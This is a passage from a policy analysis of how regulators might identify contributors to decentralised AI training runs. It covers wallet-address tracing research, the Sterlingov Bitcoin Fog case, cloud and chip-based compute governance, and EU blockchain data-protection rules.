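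That reconstruction would take about 93,000 files, or 180 terabytes. If a few files were missing, the rebuilt model would differ slightly from the published one, and the investigator couldn't tell who was responsible for the difference. The 2025 run is easier to reconstruct because its network reduced each round's combined change to a plus or minus sign for each parameter, so that newcomers could catch up from an older copy of the model. Those combined changes are enough to rebuild the model, but not to work out how much each participant contributed.

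The ledger also has no record of the fine-tuning that Covenant AI did outside the network to make the chat version. The fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens and about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.3% of the compute used for pre-training.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers document such steps in signed statements about a model's data, code, settings and hardware, tied to a hash of the finished file. A user can then confirm that the statements are about the exact file they downloaded. The signature makes it hard for the developer to deny having made the statements, though the statements may still be false. For a permissionless run, the coordinator could sign for the code and the final file but would have to rely on what contributors report about their hardware.

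### Psyche's ledger

Psyche stores a separate list of participants for each training run in a smart contract, so the contract connects a key to a particular run. On Bittensor, an investigator has to use dates and the organisers' publications to work out which run a subnet was hosting at a given time.

For the test network, Nous Research's application emails may also link those keys to people or companies. But a list of participants is no better than Bittensor's scores at establishing what a machine computed.

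## How well wallet addresses can be traced to people

Investigators looking for the owner of a contributor's key can group addresses that seem to belong to the same person, based on how those addresses move money. They can also ask an exchange which customer bought or sold tokens through an address, or look for the internet connection from which the owner used it. Exchanges, internet providers and cloud companies have the names, and most of the work is finding out which of them to ask.

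### Grouping Bitcoin addresses

Researchers have measured tracing most thoroughly on Bitcoin, whose ledger has two features that help them. First, a Bitcoin balance consists of separate amounts at various addresses. If no single amount covers a payment, the wallet combines several and signs with the key to each address, so those addresses almost certainly have the same owner. Second, the wallet must spend each amount whole, so any surplus comes back as change, often to a new address. Anyone who can tell the change from the payment can link the new address to the same owner.

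Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues used both features in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). They made 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, shops and other businesses, and labelled 1,070 addresses that these businesses used. They then grouped the ledger's 12 million addresses and used the labels to name 2,197 groups, which contained over 1.8 million addresses.

Most of the names belonged to businesses, and Meiklejohn and colleagues did not set out to identify ordinary users. They argued that an agency with subpoena power could do so, because anyone who wanted to turn a large sum into ordinary money had to use one of a few big exchanges.

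"A Fistful of Bitcoins" estimated its error rate by counting how often an address labelled as single-use change later received money again, because it had no list of true change addresses to check against. This happened with 13% of the labels, but many of these cases were not errors. They came from dice games that pay winnings back to the address that placed the bet. Allowing for these games and waiting a week before labelling an address reduced the rate to 0.17%. The true rate is probably higher, since a wrongly labelled address that was never used again would not be counted as an error.

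Even with an error rate of 0.17%, the method put the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road in a single group of 1.6 million addresses. One false link is enough to merge two large groups, so Meiklejohn and colleagues had to add rules and remove some links by hand.

Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, had much better data for checking. People sometimes spend their change together with other money from the original address, which later reveals where the change went. They collected 35.26 million such transactions, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier found 82% of the change while mistaking 0.06% of payments for change. A simple vote among existing rules found about 39% at the same error rate.

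They then applied a stricter version, with an error rate of 0.044%, to about 300 million transactions whose change was unknown. If the rate held, the number of false links would be

300,000,000 × 0.00044 ≈ 130,000.

The result was a single group of 224 million addresses, which included 113 of the 273 businesses and other services whose addresses the researchers knew. They prevented most of the false mergers by not merging two groups if one appeared to be paying the other. Seven false mergers between known services remained, rising to 60 when they raised the allowed error rate to 1%.

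These are good results for Bitcoin, but the data came from people who reuse addresses and combine their money, so more careful users are underrepresented, as Möser and Narayanan acknowledge. They may also be underrepresented in an older figure. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) reports that joint spending alone can identify more than 69% of the addresses in the wallets of people who use lightweight Bitcoin software.

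### Ledgers that keep accounts

Ethereum, Solana and Bittensor keep balances in accounts instead. An ordinary transfer moves money from one account to another and leaves the remainder where it was. It involves no joint spending and produces no change, so the two Bitcoin methods cannot be used on it.

People who use account-based currencies tend to keep the same few addresses, so each address reveals more about its owner. For this reason, Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain is Watching You*, consider these currencies worse for privacy than Bitcoin. Bittensor's contributors also tend to keep the same addresses, because their reputation is tied to their keys.

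Béres and colleagues tested whether habits give people away on Ethereum. They collected readable account names that people had posted on Twitter, and found 129 that belonged to exactly two addresses. For each of these addresses, they ranked about 3,300 others by how similar they were in the times of day they were active, the fees they paid and the addresses they dealt with. The best method, which used only the network of transactions, gained 1.6 bits of information about the owner. This reduces the number of candidates by a factor of

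2^1.6 ≈ 3,

from about 3,300 to 1,100. It is better than guessing, but nobody could accuse a person on that basis.

Habits would probably reveal even less about contributors to a training run. Their machines work around the clock and the chain pays them automatically, so the payment times don't show when they sleep.

Exchange deposits are a more promising way to group accounts. According to *Tutela* (2022), an exchange typically creates a separate deposit address for each customer. Two addresses that send money to the same deposit address therefore very likely have the same owner, and investigators know which exchange to ask for the name. They first have to work out which addresses are deposit addresses, since exchanges don't publish a list. The method could work on Bittensor if exchanges handle TAO this way, but only for contributors who sell their rewards on an exchange.

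Investigators can also look at where an account's first money came from. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) groups Solana wallets by funding source to find traders who may be working together. It calls each group a "team", meaning a candidate group rather than a verified person or business, since two strangers who buy from the same exchange have the same source of funds. The study leaves out very active addresses to reduce this problem, but it can't give an error rate for identities without outside information about who owns the wallets.

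An investigator could apply the same idea to Bittensor by checking which accounts supplied the TAO for each registration fee, and would have the same difficulty with exchanges. Measuring the error rate would require a sample of coldkeys with known owners. Bitcoin's error rates can't be used instead, because they describe methods that don't work on accounts. Even Cardano, whose ledger extends Bitcoin's format, needed two new grouping rules, which Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone (2025) proposed in *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain*.

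### Internet addresses

A cryptocurrency transaction spreads through its network from computer to computer. Several early studies therefore connected a "super node" to almost every computer in a network and recorded which one sent each transaction first. That computer's IP address might well belong to the person who made the transaction.

Using a super node to link wallet addresses to IP addresses works less well now that most people use wallet apps, which send transactions through a company's servers. MetaMask, the most popular Ethereum wallet, relies on a service called Infura. The super node can detect only the IP addresses of the company's servers, although the company may have a record of its users' IP addresses.

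*Time Tells All* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to identify these users by timing. Shortly after a transaction goes through, the wallet app asks the company's server about its status. The messages are encrypted, but someone monitoring the connection can recognise this request by the size and order of the data packets. They can then look up which addresses had transactions confirmed just before it.

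One request leaves many candidates, so the observer repeats the process for the same connection and keeps only the addresses that appear every time. Suppose N addresses are active and each request leaves k of them as candidates. If unrelated addresses appear at random, the expected number still on the list after m requests is

N × (k/N)^m.

If a million addresses were active and each request had 1,000 candidates (both figures are illustrative), about 1,000 unrelated addresses would remain on average after one request, one after two and 0.001 after three.

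Wang and colleagues report that three or four transactions were enough to identify the right address 95.33% of the time on Ethereum's main network and 96.58% on Solana's test network. These results apply to people who make transactions infrequently, who make up 99.97% of Ethereum's users. A constantly active address would be harder to rule out because it would appear on almost every list of candidates.

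The success rate is high, but an AI regulator could rarely use the method because the observer has to monitor traffic at a point such as a border router or an internet exchange while the transactions happen. Internet providers and some governments can do that. Wang and colleagues monitored only their own devices. They obtained an IP address, so an investigator would still have to ask an internet provider for the customer's name. Bittensor's miners usually publish an IP address anyway, though it is not always their true one.

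People can deliberately obscure all these kinds of links, and most published error rates were measured on users who weren't trying to do so. But attempts to hide often fail. Béres and colleagues linked 17% of withdrawals from the smallest Tornado Cash pool to a deposit, mainly because users had been careless, although the researchers couldn't independently confirm the matches.

### *United States v. Sterlingov*

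Police and prosecutors mostly use commercial tracing software, whose makers don't publish their full methods. An American court examined the reliability of one such program, Chainalysis's Reactor, in the case of Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service for disguising the origin of bitcoins. The government's experts had used Reactor to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog and to trace payments between the service and Sterlingov.

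Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes blockchain analysis software that groups addresses that spend money together, looks for patterns typical of a particular service, and uses outside information such as data leaks, court documents and exchange records.

Sterlingov's lawyers called Chainalysis's Reactor software "junk science" and asked the judge to exclude its results. Nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor, and Chainalysis had not compiled an error rate. According to TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, which sides with the defence, the court also refused to let Sterlingov's experts see the source code.

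An expert for the defence from a rival tracing company, CipherTrace, called the attributions "unverifiable", Fortune (2024) reported. Mastercard, which owned CipherTrace, then withdrew her testimony because the data she had relied on were themselves "unverifiable and unauditable". The defence replied, fairly, that this was its point about blockchain tracing, but the reply didn't persuade the judge.

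Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence and explained his reasons in an opinion of 29 February 2024. An FBI analyst had testified that subpoenaed exchange records consistently confirmed Reactor's attributions. The analyst had also traced undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog by hand and got the same result. A competitor's software grouped the addresses in a similar, though not identical, way. A cooperating defendant in another case had reviewed a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct. Sterlingov had accepted that the software correctly linked Bitcoin Fog to his accounts.

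The judge acknowledged the lack of a compiled error rate but did not consider one essential. Critics can point out that the official commentary on the expert evidence rule, quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*, advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

The 99.9146% figure comes from one person's review of one set of addresses, so it is not a general accuracy rate. If it did apply to the 900,000 addresses attributed to Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of them would be wrongly attributed. Those errors would hardly matter for showing that a large service existed and where most of its money went, but they would matter a great deal to someone whose only connection to the case was one of those 770 addresses.

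The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and the court sentenced him to 150 months in prison. The federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

The case is of limited help to an AI regulator. The judge relied partly on academic support for grouping addresses by joint spending, which doesn't occur in ordinary transfers on Bittensor or Solana. A prosecutor trying to identify a contributor on those networks would have to show that other methods are reliable. Reactor's output was also only part of the evidence against Sterlingov, which included forum posts, IP addresses and material found in his possession.

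### What an error rate means for 1,000 keys

Suppose a regulator wants to name the owners of all 1,000 keys that contributed to a training run. Investigators manage to link 40% of the keys to a name, and 5% of those links are wrong. Both percentages are illustrative, because the studies described here don't provide either figure for a training network. The investigators name 400 owners and get

400 × 0.95 = 380

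right and 20 wrong. They can't name the other 600. Different assumptions give quite different results:

| Keys linked to a name | Links that are wrong | Correctly named | Wrongly named | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 198 | 2 | 800 |
| 40% | 5% | 380 | 20 | 600 |
| 70% | 10% | 630 | 70 | 300 |

The errors are more serious if the regulator is looking for something rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 keys belong to companies that are barred from taking part. The investigators identify four of these (40%), but they also wrongly connect about ten of the other 990 keys (1%) to a barred company. Most of the roughly 14 keys they flag therefore don't belong to barred companies.

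The calculation gives averages, but errors may come in batches. If the investigators mistake an exchange's address for one contributor's, they may attribute the keys of dozens of the exchange's customers to that person. Similarly, if one contributor owns 50 of the keys, a single correct link is enough to identify the owner of all 50.

### One suspect or every contributor

Tracing works best when investigators start with one suspect. They can spend months on a single key, subpoena several companies and check each link against other evidence. They also need the owner to have made only one mistake, such as using an exchange years before or after the training run. The ledger keeps old transactions, and investigators can use later ones to interpret them. Möser and Narayanan could build their dataset only because people's later payments revealed where the change from earlier payments had gone.

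A know-your-customer rule, by contrast, requires a business to identify every customer in advance, not just suspects. Some customers will use false documents, so its records will contain errors too. But the business can turn away anyone who provides no identification. An investigator who can't trace a key can't do this, because the key's owner has already taken part.

Identifying everyone by tracing is much harder than identifying most people. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributor IDs. If investigators could name the owner of each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of naming all 70 would be

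0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

On average they would miss three or four, and these would probably include the contributors who had taken the most care to hide.

Tracing also comes too late to keep a barred company from getting a copy of the model. To prevent that, somebody would have to check the company's identity before it joined the network.

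## Proposals for identifying contributors and using the ledger for oversight

Checking contributors before they join would avoid the main weakness of tracing. The most detailed proposals would have cloud companies do this or build the checks into chips, but they mainly concern large developers in large data centres and make almost no use of wallet addresses.

### Identity checks at the cloud company

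Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggested setting the threshold at the amount used for the best models of the time, such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Cloud companies could work out a customer's total operations from their billing records, without looking at code or data. Warnings would go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

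The checks resemble a bank's. The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the home address and identity number of anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. It would report customers who match a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their funding is unclear. Egan and Heim's list doesn't include wallet addresses, but a contributor who pays the bill with token rewards might well match the high-risk profile.

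This scheme would have missed everyone who contributed to Covenant-72B. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall far below the threshold or clearly above it, because frontier training takes thousands of chips and developers prefer to have them in one cluster. A wallet-based run can use a lot of computing power in total even though each customer uses little. Holding one place for the whole Covenant-72B run would have cost about $97,000, or roughly one five-hundredth of GPT-4's $50 million.

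The government could lower the threshold. Dividing Covenant-72B's total among the places that counted in an average round gives

4.75 × 10²³ / 16.9 ≈ 2.8 × 10²² FLOP

per place. But a threshold at that level would also apply to anyone who kept a single server with eight B200s busy for about 45 days. Egan and Heim specifically wanted to avoid this, since it would burden ordinary businesses and produce more information than officials could use. They expected compliance to be cheap because only a handful of customers would be affected, and that argument fails if the threshold is low enough to include contributors. Banking shows how expensive broad checks can become. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

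Cloud companies could also compare their records to find a training run spread across several of them. American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would help find a single developer with accounts at several companies, but not a training network whose contributors are all different customers.

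Kryś and colleagues, who include Egan, suggest looking instead at how much data rented machines exchange and with which IP addresses. On Bittensor, a cloud company could easily do part of this by searching the public table of participants for its own IP addresses, though it would miss contributors who had entered a false address.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with AI development. Any such obligation covers only the provider's own machines. Egan and Heim left open whether to extend their scheme to companies that sell hardware or use their own, and thought that doing so would probably need new legal authority.

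### Stopping a run or a model

Kryś and colleagues also worry that a dangerous model could be hard to shut down. Officials can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, but running it for large numbers of users still takes specialised chips, usually in a data centre whose owner officials can contact. If a peer-to-peer network both trained and ran the model, there might be no such owner. The network would also survive the loss of a few machines, because the others could reorganise and bring in replacements. Developers of decentralised AI have recognised this problem but have no clear solution.

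Kryś and colleagues recommend assessing the marginal risk of these networks, meaning the danger a network adds to that already posed by other AI models. They don't conclude that governments should restrict the networks, and they think intervention may be unnecessary if the networks remain far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve. They compare peer-to-peer training with blockchains such as Ethereum in how the machines are organised, but not in how participants identify themselves.

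*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that developers who don't want to be regulated may arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

### Checks built into chips

Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rates them on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". None of them involves wallets. Know-your-customer checks get the second-best rating, "near-term", because cloud companies would still have to coordinate. Cloud companies can't check contributors who own their machines, but some of the other mechanisms could cover them.

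One of these would establish where a chip is. A server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within t seconds can be at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. It could show that a contributor's chip was not in an embargoed country, but not who was using it or where their company had its headquarters.

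Another mechanism would count a chip's operations. In one design, each chip contains 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together, the blocks would take up less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops functioning properly if nobody renews the allowance. Chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

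A meter alone also doesn't show which chips are working on the same model. A network would have to link each chip to a training run, for instance by having the chip sign the contributor's hotkey along with its count. The gaming cards that Pluralis' contributors already own could not be used in such a system.

Contributors can also tamper with the chips they hold. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs most people more than complying and leaves traces that inspectors can find. This standard is reasonable for data centres, but few governments would send inspectors into people's homes to check graphics cards.

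The political objections may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Whoever can switch off chips remotely has power over every country that imports them, and today that would mostly be the United States. Ansari expects importing countries to resist and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how governments would share that power.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that regulating computing power to govern AI is a mistake. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes AI as a product of four things that developed together: computing devices, networks, data and software. On this view, no clear line separates AI from the rest of computing, so a government that wants to control AI in general has to control all four. Mueller concludes in a related paper that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing".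 Such control would restrict free expression, competition and people's freedom to experiment. The alternative is to regulate particular applications.

Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position on compute governance and concedes that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

But the objection is much weaker against checks on a few very large customers than against checks on everyone. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and this doesn't require the government to control all uses of money. Similarly, a cloud company can identify customers who spend $50 million on chips without checking the others. Identifying all 303 participants in Node0, by contrast, would mean checking people who own gaming computers. The smaller the contributors a government wants to identify, the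 closer it gets to the general control of computing that Mueller describes.

Regulating applications works regardless of who trained the model. A hospital that uses Covenant-72B can be responsible for its safety without knowing anything about hotkeys. However, such rules don't stop a barred company from joining a run and copying the model, and they are hard to enforce against someone who uses an open model in private.

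### Other places to put the duty

The coordinator is the obvious choice to bear a legal duty for the runs completed so far, since each had an organiser whom officials could find. A law could require the coordinator only to report the run, including its expected size and the subnet it uses. This would be a small burden and would leave the run open to everyone. Requiring the coordinator to identify every contributor would turn a permissionless run into one with an allowlist, which Psyche's test network showed is technically feasible. Neither duty would be much use if the coordinator were also pseudonymous.

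#### Credentials tied to a key

Registration could instead involve checking one fact about the contributor without publishing a name. An issuer, such as a bank or a government agency, checks the contributor's documents and signs a statement that the holder of a given key does not live in an embargoed country. The contributor presents this credential when registering, and validators refuse to score hotkeys without one. The issuer knows which name belongs to each key, so a court could order it to disclose the name.

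A zero-knowledge proof would make this more private. The contributor would prove that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. One person could then use the same credential for fifty hotkeys, but there is a standard way to prevent this. The credential contains a secret number s, and the contributor's software calculates a tag

tag = H(s, subnet),

where H is a hash function. The proof also shows that the contributor calculated the tag correctly. Two hotkeys that use the same credential on the same subnet produce the same tag, so the network can reject the second. On another subnet the tag is different, and nobody can link the two. If the issuer gave each person only one credential, the network would get a far better count of its contributors than the 70 IDs of Covenant-72B.

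Investigators could not get a name from the issuer with a court order, because the issuer can no longer tell which hotkey belongs to whom. The network could require an encrypted copy of the name that only a court can open. Thieves would then have a reason to steal the keys to those names, and a government could misuse them.

Both versions prove only that somebody passed a check. That person may have lent or sold the credential, or may be running the machines for a barred company. The American rule on remote access also depends on who a company's ultimate parent is, and finding that out is much harder than checking one person's passport.

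PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, reports that companies are exploring zero-knowledge proofs for age and identity checks. Bittensor's and Pluralis's joining guides don't mention such credentials, so there is no evidence on how many contributors would accept them.

#### Exchanges and the public ledger

A law could require token exchanges to report customers whose deposits come from keys registered on a training subnet. Exchanges could look up these keys on the ledger, but most of the customers they reported would have done nothing wrong.

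A regulator could also read the ledger itself, which would take little more than an archive node and a few analysts. It could roughly estimate a run's total compute from the number of active keys and the hardware that the organisers ask for. For Covenant-72B, 24.4 active contributors with eight B200s each, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, would perform

24.4 × 8 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

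a day. Over 81 days this comes to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two and a half times the actual figure. An error of that size is acceptable if the purpose is to decide which runs to ask about. The regulator would then still need a coordinator who has to answer, so reading the ledger works best together with a duty on coordinators.

| Where | Who has the duty | Contributors or runs covered | What officials learn | Main cost | Experience so far |
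|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The organiser of the run | Runs with an organiser whom officials can find | The run's size; contributors' names if the organiser must collect them | Low for a report; loss of open entry for a full list | EU duties for model providers; Psyche's allowlist |
| Registration | Issuers of credentials, and validators | Runs whose validators insist on a credential | Whether a contributor meets a condition; names only in some designs | Probably fewer contributors | None in the networks' joining guides |
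| Cloud company | The company that rents out the machines | Contributors who rent | Names and chip-hours | High if the threshold is low enough to include contributors | Customer records in India |
| Token exchange | The exchange | Contributors who buy or sell tokens there | Names and payments | Many reports about innocent customers | Identity checks, but for money laundering |
| Chip | Chipmakers | Owners and renters of new chips | Location or number of operations | Years of development; resistance from importing countries | H100s have counters, but not tamper-resistant ones |
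| Public ledger | The regulator | Every registered key on the network | Keys, scores and payments, without names | Low | Academic studies; no public example from an AI regulator |

### The case for open participation

Some people have good reasons not to give their names. A list of hotkeys and their owners would reveal more than a bank's customer list, because anyone could look up what each owner earned on the ledger. Thieves could use the list to choose targets, and a leak would be permanent, since contributors can't erase their history. Key-bound credentials would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the issuer would still have contributors' documents on file.

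Open networks may also help people who can't afford a data centre or who live in countries without one. Ansari cites research finding that countries with no public cloud for AI have little prospect of influencing the technology through its hardware. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, argue that the need for large clusters gives big companies a structural advantage. Their system splits a model into blocks that machines can train independently, so each machine needs only a few gigabytes of graphics memory.

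The experiments are still very small. In the main test of shared training, six workers on a single eight-chip server trained a model to predict text one byte at a time. Its error score was 1.385, against about 1.32 for the same kind of model trained conventionally. Another test connected three machines over the public internet. Toth and Oprisa describe their claim as limited. They work for Spheroid Labs, the company developing the system.

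The argument about access is also weaker for Covenant-72B, the largest run. A place in it cost about as much as a luxury car, so an identity check would not have been the main obstacle for people without capital. Pluralis supports the argument better, because people could contribute with hardware they already had at home.

Another argument for open networks is that they limit the power of the biggest AI companies. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could help individuals and nations keep their political and economic influence. They also expect networks to have an advantage in training on private data, such as conversations or car sensor readings, because the data can stay with its owners. Supporters of compute governance, including Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, acknowledge that it could introduce new risks to society.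 Ansari lists several, such as leading companies shaping the rules to shut out competitors and authoritarian governments using them for repression.

Open entry doesn't by itself spread power. In the median Bittensor subnet, 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and Pluralis supplied most of the computing power for one of its own public runs. Kryś and colleagues point out that big companies can also adopt any improvement in decentralised training that suits them. The networks would be a more convincing check on concentrated power if their contributors had more say in what to train.

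The best argument against identifying every contributor now is probably that the runs are still small. Even Covenant-72B was far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But networks can grow faster than governments can write rules, and metered chips would take most of a decade to introduce.

One compromise would be to require identification only when a run approaches a compute threshold, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. A trigger at half the EU's threshold would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so it would not have affected any run so far. But on a network like Subnet 3, every contributor would already have a copy of the half-trained model by then. Keeping the model from certain companies therefore requires checks from the start of the run, though they can start later if the aim is to know who is responsible for a large model.

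### Permanent ledgers and data protection

European data-protection law limits how regulators and networks could use the ledger. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (EDPB, 2026) treats a public key as personal data if it belongs to an individual who could be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used". This applies more clearly as tracing improves, so a regulator that relies on wallet addresses as good evidence of who trained a model would struggle to argue that they are not personal data.

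Respondents to the consultation asked the EDPB to exclude wallet addresses altogether and to exempt some public blockchains because they are decentralised. The EDPB (2026) rejected both requests in its report on the consultation.

The main conflict is over deletion. An organisation that handles personal data must delete or anonymise them once it no longer needs them, but a blockchain is designed to keep everything. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, nor does it treat the lifetime of the chain as an appropriate retention period by default. According to PPC Land, the guidelines also advise against relying on contributors' consent if the blockchain offers no way to delete the data of the people in a transaction.

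The EDPB prefers to keep personal data off the chain and store at most a cryptographic stand-in on it, such as a hash made with a secret key. Deleting the original data and the key should leave a value that nobody can connect to a person. This would suit key-bound credentials quite well, since the issuer would keep the documents for a fixed period and the ledger would hold only the proof. For comparison, European anti-money-laundering rules require companies to keep identity records for at least five years after a customer leaves. Once the issuer deleted the documents, an investigator could no longer get the contributor's name from it, although the contributor's scores and payments would remain on the ledger.

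Deleting the issuer's file might not make the hotkey anonymous. For data to be anonymous, the EDPB requires that nobody can identify the person by any reasonably likely means. An exchange may have its own record of the owner, which the network can't delete, or the owner may have mentioned the key on social media.

It is also unclear who would have to answer a contributor's request for deletion. The EDPB assigns responsibility to whoever decides why and how to process the data, which may include the operators of a blockchain's computers if they have decisive influence over the processing. It encourages such operators to form a consortium or another legal entity, and tells organisations to favour blockchains where an authority decides who may take part. Data-protection law therefore pushes networks towards an identifiable operator, which would also help AI regulators, but it discourages the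 permanent public record that would let those regulators check what the operator tells them.

Automatic scoring may also give some contributors a right to challenge the result. The EDPB notes that a smart contract can make automated decisions that people have a right to contest before a human, even after the contract has carried them out. This right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It might apply to a contributor who spent tens of thousands of dollars on hardware and then lost their place on a subnet, but Bittensor's chain evicts contributors without any human review.

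A European regulator that compiled a file on contributors from the public ledger would also be processing personal data and would need a legal basis, even though anybody can read the entries.
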